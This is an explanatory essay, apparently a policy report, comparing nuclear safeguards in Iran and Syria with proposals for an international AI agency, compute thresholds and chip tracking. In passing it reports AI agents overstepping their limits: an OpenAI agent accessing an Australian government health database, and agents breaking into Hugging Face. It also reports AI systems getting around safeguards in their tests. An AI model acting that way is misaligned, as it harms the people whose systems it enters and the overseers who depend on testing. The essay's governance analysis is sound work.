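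The freeze still probably delayed a larger plutonium stockpile, and it depended on inspectors staying at the site to confirm it. But a state that can expel inspectors and leave the treaty has little reason to fear what they report.

The Syrian case was similar. In 2011 the Board found Syria in violation of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action. The Board did not close the matter until September 2026, after the agency had resolved its outstanding questions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities*. The Syrian state news agency called the decision the end of a 15-year file, as Fares (2026) reported in *Syria says IAEA decision closes 15-year safeguards file*.

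### Iran up to November 2026

Iran has tested every part of the system. After its secret nuclear programme was exposed, inspectors investigated it and the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, which passed a series of resolutions between 2006 and 2010, several of which imposed sanctions. The pressure helped produce the 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. For a few years this was the best example of inspection and enforcement working together.

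The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to its limits. President Trump's administration considered the terms too generous and the inspections too weak. Iran later exceeded the limits and enriched uranium to 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons.

In May 2025, the IAEA reported that Iran had not credibly explained traces of undeclared nuclear material and activities at three places, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. According to a summary of the agency's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), it assessed that these places had been part of an undeclared, organized nuclear programme until the early 2000s, a conclusion that took more than twenty years to reach.

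On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States later joined the campaign. The 12 days of bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Inspectors have not returned to any of the bombed facilities.

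In November 2025, the IAEA's Board noted that earlier Security Council resolutions on Iran had applied again since 28 September, according to the agency's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). Russia and China had opposed their return. In February 2026, the agency stopped all its field work in Iran because of a new war. Around the start of June, it resumed work at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, but nowhere else.

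The most serious gap is a stock of 440 kg of highly enriched uranium in Iran, which the agency last verified before the June 2025 attacks (IAEA, 2026). At 60 per cent enrichment, it contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or roughly ten significant quantities. The imaginary plutonium plant had the same margin of error, but that uncertainty came from scales and pipes, while the uncertainty in Iran comes from inspectors' lack of access.

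The United States and Iran reached a provisional agreement in June 2026. Grossi said it required access for inspectors, but Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*. In October he again asked for immediate access, this time before the Security Council, as Al-Monitor reported in *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

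By 13 November the agency was "increasingly concerned" about the Isfahan plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. At a Board meeting six days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", and talks on a settlement were deadlocked.

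Iran blames the attacks for its refusal to let inspections resume. It told other members that it has no guarantee that information from inspections, which the United States would see as a Board member, "would not be used for further attacks", according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. The excuse is convenient for a government with a long record of hiding things, but the worry isn't absurd, since a list of nuclear sites could also help an attacker choose targets.

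Iran shows that when inspections can't be enforced, the IAEA can also lose its ability to detect violations. The agency knew a great deal about Iran's uranium while its inspectors had access, but that knowledge went out of date once Iran could keep them out and neither sanctions nor bombing persuaded it to let them back in.

### What Wasil and Brundage conclude for AI

Akash Wasil, a researcher at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, draws three lessons from Iran and from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). International inspectors are worth having because they give governments trustworthy information. Enforcement is difficult, especially when great powers disagree. No agreement will keep everyone in compliance forever, so an AI agreement should aim to buy time.

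The lesson about information needs qualification. Wasil points to the detailed reports and briefings that governments received during the investigation of Iran in the 2000s. These were valuable, but whistleblowers had already revealed where to look. Wasil leaves out the cases of Iraq and of Syria's hidden reactor, which suggest that inspectors are much less capable on their own. An AI agency would need a safe way for employees to report a secret project and permission to use intelligence from governments. It would also need the right to visit undeclared sites, which the IAEA lacked for routine inspections in Iraq.

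The record strongly supports Wasil on enforcement. The OPCW can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected violator with as little as 12 hours' notice, but like the IAEA, it relies on the Security Council for serious penalties. Its members suspended Syria's privileges in 2021 over chemical weapons, but Russia, which supported Syria, blocked stronger action in the Council. In 2024 the United States determined that Russia itself had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but the OPCW did not open an official investigation.

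The United States helped negotiate the JCPOA to restrain Iran, then became the first government to abandon it. Any AI agreement would carry the same risk of losing a country that negotiated it. If the United States or China left, no outside power could easily make it return, given their lead in computing power.

Wasil's advice to buy time makes sense for nuclear weapons, where a ten-year delay is valuable. In Wasil's example, governments ban the most dangerous AI research everywhere except in one secure international laboratory, which might have 10, 30 or 50 years to learn how to build superintelligence safely. This assumes that cheating is slow and that inspectors notice lapses early. Inspectors have now been away from Iran's bombed sites for about a year and a half. At the pace the UN's scientific panel found, AI agents could handle software tasks about six to twenty times longer after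 an equally long gap in AI inspections. An effective ban would slow this growth, but a secret project would have strong reasons to continue.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, favours an IAEA for AI but thinks it would not be enough to settle a crisis. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, he writes that such an agency must have access to the supply chain for AI chips and to the largest data centres, so that it could audit the systems there against safety and security standards. It must also have credibility, which would come from expert, international staff whom nearly all governments trust to stick to the facts.

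Writing during the bombing of Iran, Brundage observed that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about the country. Events since then suggest that credibility doesn't last long without access. Grossi's staff are as expert as before, but they can no longer say where the uranium is. Neutrality doesn't guarantee access either. Iran says it fears what Board members might do with the findings, and an honest inspector cannot prevent that. A government with a secret AI data centre could likewise object that inspectors' findings might be used for air strikes or cyberattacks, so an AI agency would need strict rules on who sees exact locations and security details.

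Brundage also argues that computing supply chains are easier to monitor than nuclear ones, because there is only one TSMC, the Taiwanese maker of advanced chips, and one ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for producing them, while there are nine nuclear powers. This is weak evidence because it compares suppliers of a technology with countries that already have the weapon. The underlying point is still reasonable, since a few bottlenecks are easier to watch than many, but it leaves open whether inspectors could measure AI development as they measure plutonium.

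Brundage sees some hope in governments' common interests. Few of them want AI to escape human control or make biological weapons easy to build, so they might agree on minimum standards and audit everyone who has very large amounts of computing power. A company or country could then be confident that its rivals were at least meeting those standards. The IAEA has benefited from this kind of agreement, because almost nobody wants terrorists to get plutonium, but it has struggled when a government decided that it would be safer with a bomb.

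Even with good access, inspectors face what Brundage calls a "last mile" problem. They were able to follow large-scale uranium enrichment in Iran, but the United States and Israel still disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. In AI, an agency might keep track of the ten largest data centres but not the hundred largest. It might also miss that a company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing its research.

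Inspectors might also have much less time to catch a violation with AI than with nuclear weapons. A country's *breakout time* is how long it would need to produce a weapon after deciding to do so. The JCPOA kept Iran's at around a year, long enough for inspectors to raise the alarm and diplomats to respond. Brundage thinks a dangerous change to an AI system could conceivably take hours or even seconds, though nobody knows yet. Inspectors who visited a few times a year would find a change that fast too late. Brundage suggests that AI systems might do the auditing continuously instead, but rival governments would have to trust the same software, which one of them or one of its companies may have built.

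The IAEA can find a violation without proving that a country intends to build a weapon. Director General Rafael Grossi said Syria's reactor was very efficient at making material for weapons, but added that "intentions cannot be judged". Building the reactor without declaring it was already a violation, whatever Syria intended. An AI agreement could similarly require governments to declare large training runs or data centres, and treat concealment as a violation. Inspectors then wouldn't have to prove what a company or government meant to do with its model.

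## Who has proposed an IAEA for AI, and what do they want from it?

People who call for an "IAEA for AI" want very different institutions. Some want auditors for the few largest AI systems, some want an office that collects safety standards and accident reports, and others want a treaty that forbids superintelligence. The name can fit almost any of these purposes because the real IAEA promotes nuclear technology, counts plutonium and supports a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

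### The calls of 2023

The comparison became popular in May 2023, half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Three of the company's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a short paper called *Governance of superintelligence*. They wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for projects to build superintelligence. The agency would have authority over projects above a certain threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards, and limit how widely a company deployed them. Projects well below the threshold would need no licence or audit.

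As proposed, this agency would be stronger than the IAEA, which can report a country to the Security Council but can't order it to shut down a reactor. Altman and his colleagues gave no figure for the threshold and did not explain why governments would accept such an authority. They suggested that companies start by voluntarily doing what the agency might one day require, and that individual countries then make it compulsory. They also wanted the agency to deal only with threats to humanity's survival and let each country decide what an AI may say.

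António Guterres responded the next month that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, because the IAEA combines expert knowledge with some regulatory powers, but he added that only UN member states could create one. When he spoke to the Security Council in July 2023, he named three possible models without choosing between them. They were the IAEA, which carries out inspections; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards; and the UN's climate panel, which reviews research.

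### The UN advisory body's answer in 2024

Guterres gave the question to a High-level Advisory Body on AI, which began work in October 2023. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), advised against creating an agency for now. The members cited the practical difficulty of building large international institutions. They also said they could not tell whether AI would lead to great abundance or disaster, so they concentrated on near-term risks and opportunities.

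They recommended seven lighter measures: a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a technical standards exchange, a training network, a global fund, a data framework, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to coordinate the rest. The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue came from these recommendations.

The body's members wrote that if the risks became more acute, they would revise their view, and AI might one day need an institution with more money and authority. They said it might have to set norms, monitor compliance, certify and verify systems, enforce rules, compensate people for damage and respond to emergencies, which is a longer list than the IAEA's. But the report's summary doesn't name any event or capability that should prompt governments to act, so a government that dislikes the idea can always say it is too early.

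### Altman's requests in 2026

Altman returned to the idea in February 2026 at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. He wanted a new body like the IAEA to coordinate the assessment of risks from powerful AI and make its development more transparent, according to Kalak (2026), in *Sam Altman called for the creation of an "IAEA for artificial intelligence"*, a report for the Moldovan outlet Logos Press. His main argument was that it could be disastrous for one company or country to control the technology.

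This agency would be weaker than the one in the 2023 paper, because coordinating assessments requires far less authority than restricting a product. Its subject would also be wider, since Altman named the effect of AI on jobs as a matter for collective effort, while the 2023 paper had confined the agency to threats to survival. Kalak does not report who would join or whether the organization's staff could enter a data centre.

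On 2 July 2026, Altman asked in the *Financial Times* for a "simple framework", a forum led by the United States with other governments and independent technical experts. In September he briefed a Security Council meeting on AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he called there for common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks, a fast system for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for sharing newly found vulnerabilities. None of these proposals requires inspectors. He also said that companies should build a system only if they have strong evidence that they can keep it safe, a demanding condition that would require someone to judge the evidence.

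Altman may regard these requests as steps towards the agency he described in 2023. A modest request also has a better chance in Washington. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned at the same Security Council meeting that talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Whatever the reason, Altman's proposal has changed since 2023, so people who support "Altman's IAEA" should check which version they mean.

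Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked in the meeting for something closer to the IAEA's work, though he did not name an agency. According to Xinhua, he wanted a system that would let states assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments. He also proposed a way to notify governments of incidents that affect global security, and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

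The case for incident reporting was easy to make that day because Australia's prime minister had just disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Under a shared reporting system, other governments could learn of such a breach quickly and check their own databases. Yoshua Bengio told the Council that countries first need a common definition of an AI incident. Clement Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, suggested making it compulsory to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. OpenAI's agents had broken into his company in July. Traces would be much more useful to investigators than a company's summary, but they could also reveal security holes that others have not yet fixed.

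### Chesterman and Hall's international agency

The most developed 2026 proposal for a general agency comes from two academics, Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore and Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton. Both were involved in the UN advisory body that decided against an agency in 2024. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, ask for a blueprint for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. They argue that since 2024 AI has advanced faster, relations between states have hardened, and the risks are "no longer speculative". These are roughly the changes that the advisory body said would make it reconsider.

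Their agency would keep a global store of evidence and support common standards for safety tests, model evaluation, incident reporting and monitoring. It would help governments strengthen their regulators and give them a trusted place to share information about the most serious risks. It would not license every model. The existing network of national AI institutes could do much of the technical work, and the agency would give it a permanent home and open it to poorer countries.

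Most of this resembles the IAEA's early work of research, advice and training more than its later inspections. Only "monitoring" could mean inspections, and Chesterman and Hall do not explain what the agency would monitor or whether a company could refuse. Ruling out a licence for *every* model also leaves room for licensing a few of the largest. Governments would disagree on these decisions, so leaving them for the blueprint may have been prudent, but it makes it hard to judge how strong the agency would be.

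They are much clearer about how to begin. In their view, waiting for all countries to agree would mean paralysis, so willing states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and responsible companies should start without a universal treaty. They consider the United States and China indispensable in the long run, but don't want either to be able to block the start. They name Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland, Singapore, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states as countries that could start the process.

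This is a sensible way to get an agency started, but it carries a risk that Chesterman and Hall should take seriously, since they want every country to take part. None of the countries they name is in Africa or Latin America. The advisory body looked at seven AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 belonged to none. If the agency starts with the countries that usually join, it might write its standards before the others arrive. Those governments may then prefer WAICO, which admitted them from the start.

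### Heads of government ask for mandatory testing

In September 2026, national leaders took up the idea, which academics and executives had proposed earlier. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which cites recent cases of AI systems getting around the safeguards in their tests. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had joined by publication, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). A day later, Stanciuc counted 21 countries and the European Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

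*World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the leaders want mandatory safety testing for frontier models, shared reporting of incidents and possibly a UN-backed institution to oversee the models. Mandatory testing comes close to licensing only if a model that fails cannot go on sale, since otherwise a company could ignore the result.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes a campaign for AI controls by a club of Western presidents and prime ministers, and compares it to the nuclear arms treaties of the early atomic age. But the name of Carney's body resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which governments created after the 2008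 financial crisis to watch for dangers in the banking system and coordinate national regulators. That board has no inspectors and cannot make binding rules. If it is Carney's model, the body he proposes would be much weaker than either the IAEA or a nuclear arms treaty.

### Rules like those for nuclear weapons

On 16 September 2026, Ivonne A-Baki, a diplomat from Ecuador and Lebanon whom Tonga nominated for UN Secretary-General, called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), a Lithuanian version of the AFP interview, reports her warning that the world was close to a third world war and that AI would make it more dangerous. It also reports that she wanted the United States and China to reach an understanding on the technology's future, and thought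 that a Secretary-General could step in where the Security Council was paralysed.

A-Baki did not describe an agency, and the comparison with nuclear weapons does not imply one. The rules for those weapons come mainly from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and agreements between the nuclear powers, and the IAEA has no authority over the arsenals of the five states that the treaty allows to keep them. Applied literally to AI, the same rules would let the United States and China keep the most powerful systems while every other country promised to go without them. Few developing countries would accept that, and A-Baki presumably did not intend it, having said that everyone must have a voice.

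Her remarks matter more as a sign of the political mood. She was one of eight candidates for the post, and she evidently thought supporting strict control of AI would help her campaign. She also described herself as a very good friend of President Trump, whose administration opposes anything resembling global governance of AI.

### Miotti's ban on superintelligence

Andrea Miotti wants to prohibit the most dangerous systems rather than supervise them. He runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for human control of advanced AI. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that nobody knows how to control an AI vastly more capable than people, and that research on the problem is falling further behind. If so, an audit is pointless because there is no safe standard to check a system against. He therefore considers pre-release tests far from sufficient.

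Under Miotti's plan, the United States would first ban superintelligence at home and then negotiate an international agreement. Each member would make sure that nobody built it on its territory, and members would check on one another under the Cold War principle of "trust but verify". If a country outside the agreement tried to build it, members could respond with export controls, sanctions or cooperation between intelligence services. He thinks verification is possible because advanced chips come from very few suppliers and the largest data centres use as much electricity as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, followed the construction of one such data centre in the United Arab Emirates with freely available satellite pictures.

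Miotti's article names no agency to check compliance. Members might do it themselves with satellites and spies, as the United States and the Soviet Union largely did. That would suit countries with good intelligence services, but the others would have to trust what those countries reported. A separate draft treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency to do the checking.

Deciding where the ban begins is harder, because superintelligence doesn't exist and the treaty has to define the forbidden training run before anyone has carried it out. If the limit is too high, a company could build superintelligence by accident, and if it is too low, the treaty would also ban models that hospitals and laboratories want. Miotti also warns that better algorithms and chips could, within a few years, make superintelligence cheap enough to build without being detected. A ban enforced by monitoring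 very large data centres would then have to cover smaller and smaller ones, or it would stop working.

He answers doubts about the politics by recalling that people once thought nuclear non-proliferation hopeless too, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That record is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty only took effect in 1970 and fear of retaliation probably explains much of that restraint. His evidence of support is stronger. In autumn 2025, Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, both backed a prohibition, though they agree on very little else. More than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have called for binding limits on the most powerful AI.

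### The discussion in Russian media

*Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), published by the Russian news site Lenta.ru on 5 October, discussed whether an AI counterpart of the IAEA was feasible but did not name a specific plan. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, referred to "calls for a comprehensive ban". The article also mentioned a three-stage plan by Amodei to restrain the industry's growth. The leaders' call, which included a possible UN-backed institution, had come two weeks earlier. The phrase "counterpart of the IAEA" therefore covered several different ideas.

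Kozyulin thought such an agency unlikely because verification would be "practically impossible". He pointed to the secrecy of advanced projects, the huge number of users, and how easily AI spreads and developers can build it into other products. Secrecy would be a problem for any inspector. The number of users matters much less for most of these proposals, which would supervise only the few companies that build frontier models. A body that only collected incident reports could be useful even if Kozyulin is right about verification.

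Other Russian outlets had raised the subject earlier. In mid-September, the weekly Argumenty i Fakty reported futurologist Evgeny Kuznetsov's view that international control of AI would need a new system of regulation (*Эксперт Кузнецов объяснил, почему ИИ нельзя контролировать по модели МАГАТЭ*, 2026).

Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA, is sceptical of creating an equivalent for AI. In July he told the Russian news agency RIA Novosti that AI is too complex for anyone to put everything happening in Russia, China and the United States "into one bag" and pretend to manage it, as Parlamentskaya Gazeta reported. He preferred a practical approach of setting some common criteria and working directly with the leading companies to obtain at least minimal guarantees. His advice is closer to Chesterman and Hall's agency than to the one OpenAI described in 2023.

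### The proposals compared

The table runs from audits of the largest systems, through incident reporting and compulsory tests, to prohibition.

| Proposal | Systems covered | Powers | Who would join | What is left vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's leaders, 2023 | Projects above a threshold of capability or compute | Inspect, audit, test and restrict deployment | Not stated | The threshold, and why states would accept it |
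| Altman in New Delhi, 2026 | Powerful AI systems | Coordinate risk assessment and transparency | Not stated | Any right to inspect |
| Chesterman and Hall, 2026 | AI in general, with attention to frontier risks | Support standards, incident reporting and monitoring; train regulators | Willing states first, the US and China later | What "monitoring" means; whether to license any models |
| Stubb, Støre and other leaders, 2026 | Frontier models | Mandatory tests and shared incident reports | More than 20 governments at the start | Whether to create an institution at all |
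| A-Baki, 2026 | AI in general | Rules akin to those for nuclear weapons | The US and China above all | Nearly everything else |
| Miotti, 2026 | Superintelligence | Ban, mutual verification, sanctions on outsiders | The US first, then other states | Who verifies, and where the ban begins |

The range of systems covered does not steadily narrow or widen from top to bottom. OpenAI's leaders and Miotti disagree about whether anyone should build superintelligence, yet both would focus on a few very large projects. A-Baki's comparison, which suggests arms control, and Chesterman and Hall's agency, which would mostly offer advice, both apply to AI in general.

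### Do companies want an agency because it is far away?

Some critics suspect that AI companies like the idea of an international agency because it won't exist for years. A parliament can pass a binding law fairly soon, but an agency needs a treaty, ratifications, a budget and trained inspectors, and any large country can delay it. A company could publicly support the agency while lobbying against the law.

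There is evidence for this suspicion. In June 2023, a month after OpenAI's leaders published their paper, *Time* magazine reported that the company had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. Stokel-Walker (2026) observes in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that AI companies have tended to ask governments for quick action that would not slow development. Chesterman and Hall, who want an agency themselves, complain that many companies ask for trust while resisting outside scrutiny and liability for harm.

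Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, free of state control, to write rules for testing and audits, according to *Гонка развития генеративного ИИ сменяется гонкой контроля* (2026), an article from the Russian publisher Open Systems that cites The Information. They hope to launch it in early 2027. If it works well, it could produce useful tests, but it could also give the companies a reason to tell legislators that the industry is already dealing with the matter.

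Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, wants immediate limits on AI companies without waiting for an institution. He responded to the leaders' call with a statement titled *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (2026). Recursive self-improvement means using AI to build better AI, which the companies are already doing.

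But not all company leaders prefer distant rules. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American regulator and argued that waiting for global consensus could take too long. He modeled it on FINRA, the body through which the US securities industry regulates itself under government supervision. Developers would submit frontier models for testing about 30 days before release, voluntarily at first, and the test could later become a condition of access to the American market. *Контроль за найпотужнішим ШІ* (2026), an article from the Ukrainian site InternetUA, gives the details. The industry would pay for most of the regulator's work, so the regulator would need firm protection from the companies it tests.

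Amodei has gone further and asked developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight catch up. Stokel-Walker reports that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk have said they back the idea but have not helped work out the details.

The suspicion also applies to only some of the people who want an agency. Chesterman, Hall, Stubb and Støre have no AI company to protect, and Miotti would forbid what OpenAI exists to build. They want an agency because national laws apply only within a country's borders. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published in November, similarly says that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone. Guterres also wants both national and international regulation, and told the Security Council that month that AI companies must be as accountable as the makers of aircraft and medicines,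 according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

National rules and an international agency are only partly alternatives, because the agency would depend on the rules. IAEA inspectors would have little to check if national regulators did not make plant operators keep records. An AI agency would likewise need national laws that require companies to declare large training runs, keep test results and admit auditors. OpenAI's own paper put national rules before the international agency.

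Legislators could test a company's support for an international agency by drafting a national law that requires now the audits the company says it wants the agency to conduct later. If the company lobbies against the law, legislators have good reason to discount its speeches about an IAEA for AI.

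## Could inspectors check AI development as they check nuclear material?

Inspectors could probably count the chips in the world's largest data centres and, after some years of engineering, check roughly what those chips are doing. They would find it much harder to locate small data centres that a government wanted to hide. How much this matters depends on how many chips a dangerous project needs, and that number is falling.

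*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed design for such inspections. It was written by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, who think superintelligence would plausibly lead to human extinction. The paper includes fifteen articles of treaty text for a halt that could last decades. Another text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This draft would create the International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA), and its drafters call their numbers guesses. The two texts share most of their wording but differ on who would be in charge.

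### Who would run it

Scher and colleagues would give most of the power to an Executive Council that starts with two members, the United States and China. The Council would act only if both agreed, and either could veto the decisions of a Coalition Technical Body. That body's staff would track chips, check how owners use them and define forbidden research. The ISIA would be more like the IAEA. All its members would meet in a conference with one vote each, and a council of 15 would decide most questions by majority. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats on the 15-member council but no vetoes.

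This difference matters most for challenge inspections of suspected sites. Both texts require a government to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision, up to 20 times a year. Eight of 15 votes would be enough to send ISIA inspectors, but the other design requires consensus on the Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Each would still have its satellites and spies, and Scher and colleagues may be right that neither would join on other terms. But requiring consensus eliminates surprise visits to the two countries with by far the most computing power.

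### What companies could train

Both texts ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros) and require permission for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. They also ban *post-training*, meaning further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP, because many capable models are already public and nobody can recall them.

Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, a company that wanted to use 5 × 10^22 FLOP to train a translation model would first show the Technical Body its code, its training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would check that the company used only techniques from an approved list, and both would have to agree in writing before training started. The inspectors couldn't take any data away. The Technical Body could ask for copies of the unfinished model, and could order a pause if the model's abilities looked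 worrying. If the ISIA didn't answer within 30 days, that would count as approval, though it could extend the deadline.

The proposed limit is low enough that developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025. One of them, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they propose limiting training compute instead, with a wide safety margin.

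Other proposals set the limit much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that only four specify a threshold. The bans in those four start at between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. The plan that Andrea Miotti co-wrote in 2025 is at the high end.

### From a threshold to a number of chips

Inspectors can't see a FLOP, but they can see chips and work out how long a forbidden run would take:

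**time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)**

Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that a training run achieves, which is below 100 per cent because chips spend some of their time waiting for data. At 40 per cent utilisation, 1,000 chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second each would together perform 1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^17 operations per second. A training run of 10^24 operations would then take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 10,000 chips, it would take about three days.

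Scher and colleagues measure clusters in *H100-equivalents*, named after a widely used Nvidia chip that performs about 10^15 operations per second at standard precision. They assume that developers use less precise arithmetic, which doubles the speed, and reach 50 per cent utilisation. Their times are therefore about 40 per cent as long as those in the example above.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP (needs permission) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (banned) | Target for registering clusters of this size |
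|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

The agreement's main hardware rule would require owners to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared and monitored building. As the row for 16 chips shows, a cluster at that limit would need two years to reach the banned level of training compute. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

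The treaty text gives governments 120 days to find, register and consolidate every cluster above 16, but the designers' targets in the table allow about two years to find the smallest of these. A government that was doing its best could therefore be in breach once the 120 days had passed.

### Tracking chips and watching data centres

The register resembles the nuclear material accounts that IAEA inspectors check. Governments would list the location, type and number of chips in each covered cluster, with serial numbers where available, and update the list at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until the Technical Body had certified its destruction.

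Inspectors would start tracking new chips at the factory. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in AI chips, so tracking would be easier, but Taiwan's disputed status is a problem. Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites through an arrangement with the United States, although Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A factory would have to stop making AI chips if inspectors could not track its output.

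Inspectors would first need continuous physical access to the data centres. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure electricity use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to check that it gives the same result. If none of this gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off.

### Limits on research

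Controlling chips would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. They would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on training spread across many sites. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

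Governments would enforce these limits through national laws. Inspectors would interview researchers, place auditors in some organizations and track where people with the relevant skills work. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum abroad.

A repressive government could abuse this part of the plan most easily, because it gives officials a reason to monitor scientists and decide what they may publish. Scher and colleagues admit the danger, but argue that superintelligence controlled by a few company executives would concentrate power far more, and that narrow legal powers and transparency would limit the abuse. The first argument will persuade only people who already expect superintelligence soon. The safeguards need much more detail than the draft gives them.

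### What follows a breach

A government accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council found a breach, it could require closer monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware or call for sanctions.

As a last resort, any member could take "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. It would have to announce its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and the other members would agree in advance not to retaliate. A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it would have to remove or disable its large clusters first and could still face attack if it resumed dangerous work.

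These penalties are much harsher than the IAEA's, and they don't depend on the Security Council. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. But inspectors have not been back to the bombed sites since the strikes, and they no longer know where the uranium is. Bombing a data centre might be even less conclusive, because copies of the model could survive elsewhere.

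### The analogy as an argument

The case for copying nuclear inspection depends on four premises:

1. The dangerous product requires a scarce physical input.
2. Inspectors can count that input.
3. They can tell permitted use from misuse.
4. They can detect a violation early enough for governments to stop it.

Plutonium in a declared plant meets these conditions fairly well, despite the measurement errors. AI chips meet some of them better than critics acknowledge, but fall short in several ways that get worse as the technology improves.

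### Is there a scarce physical input?

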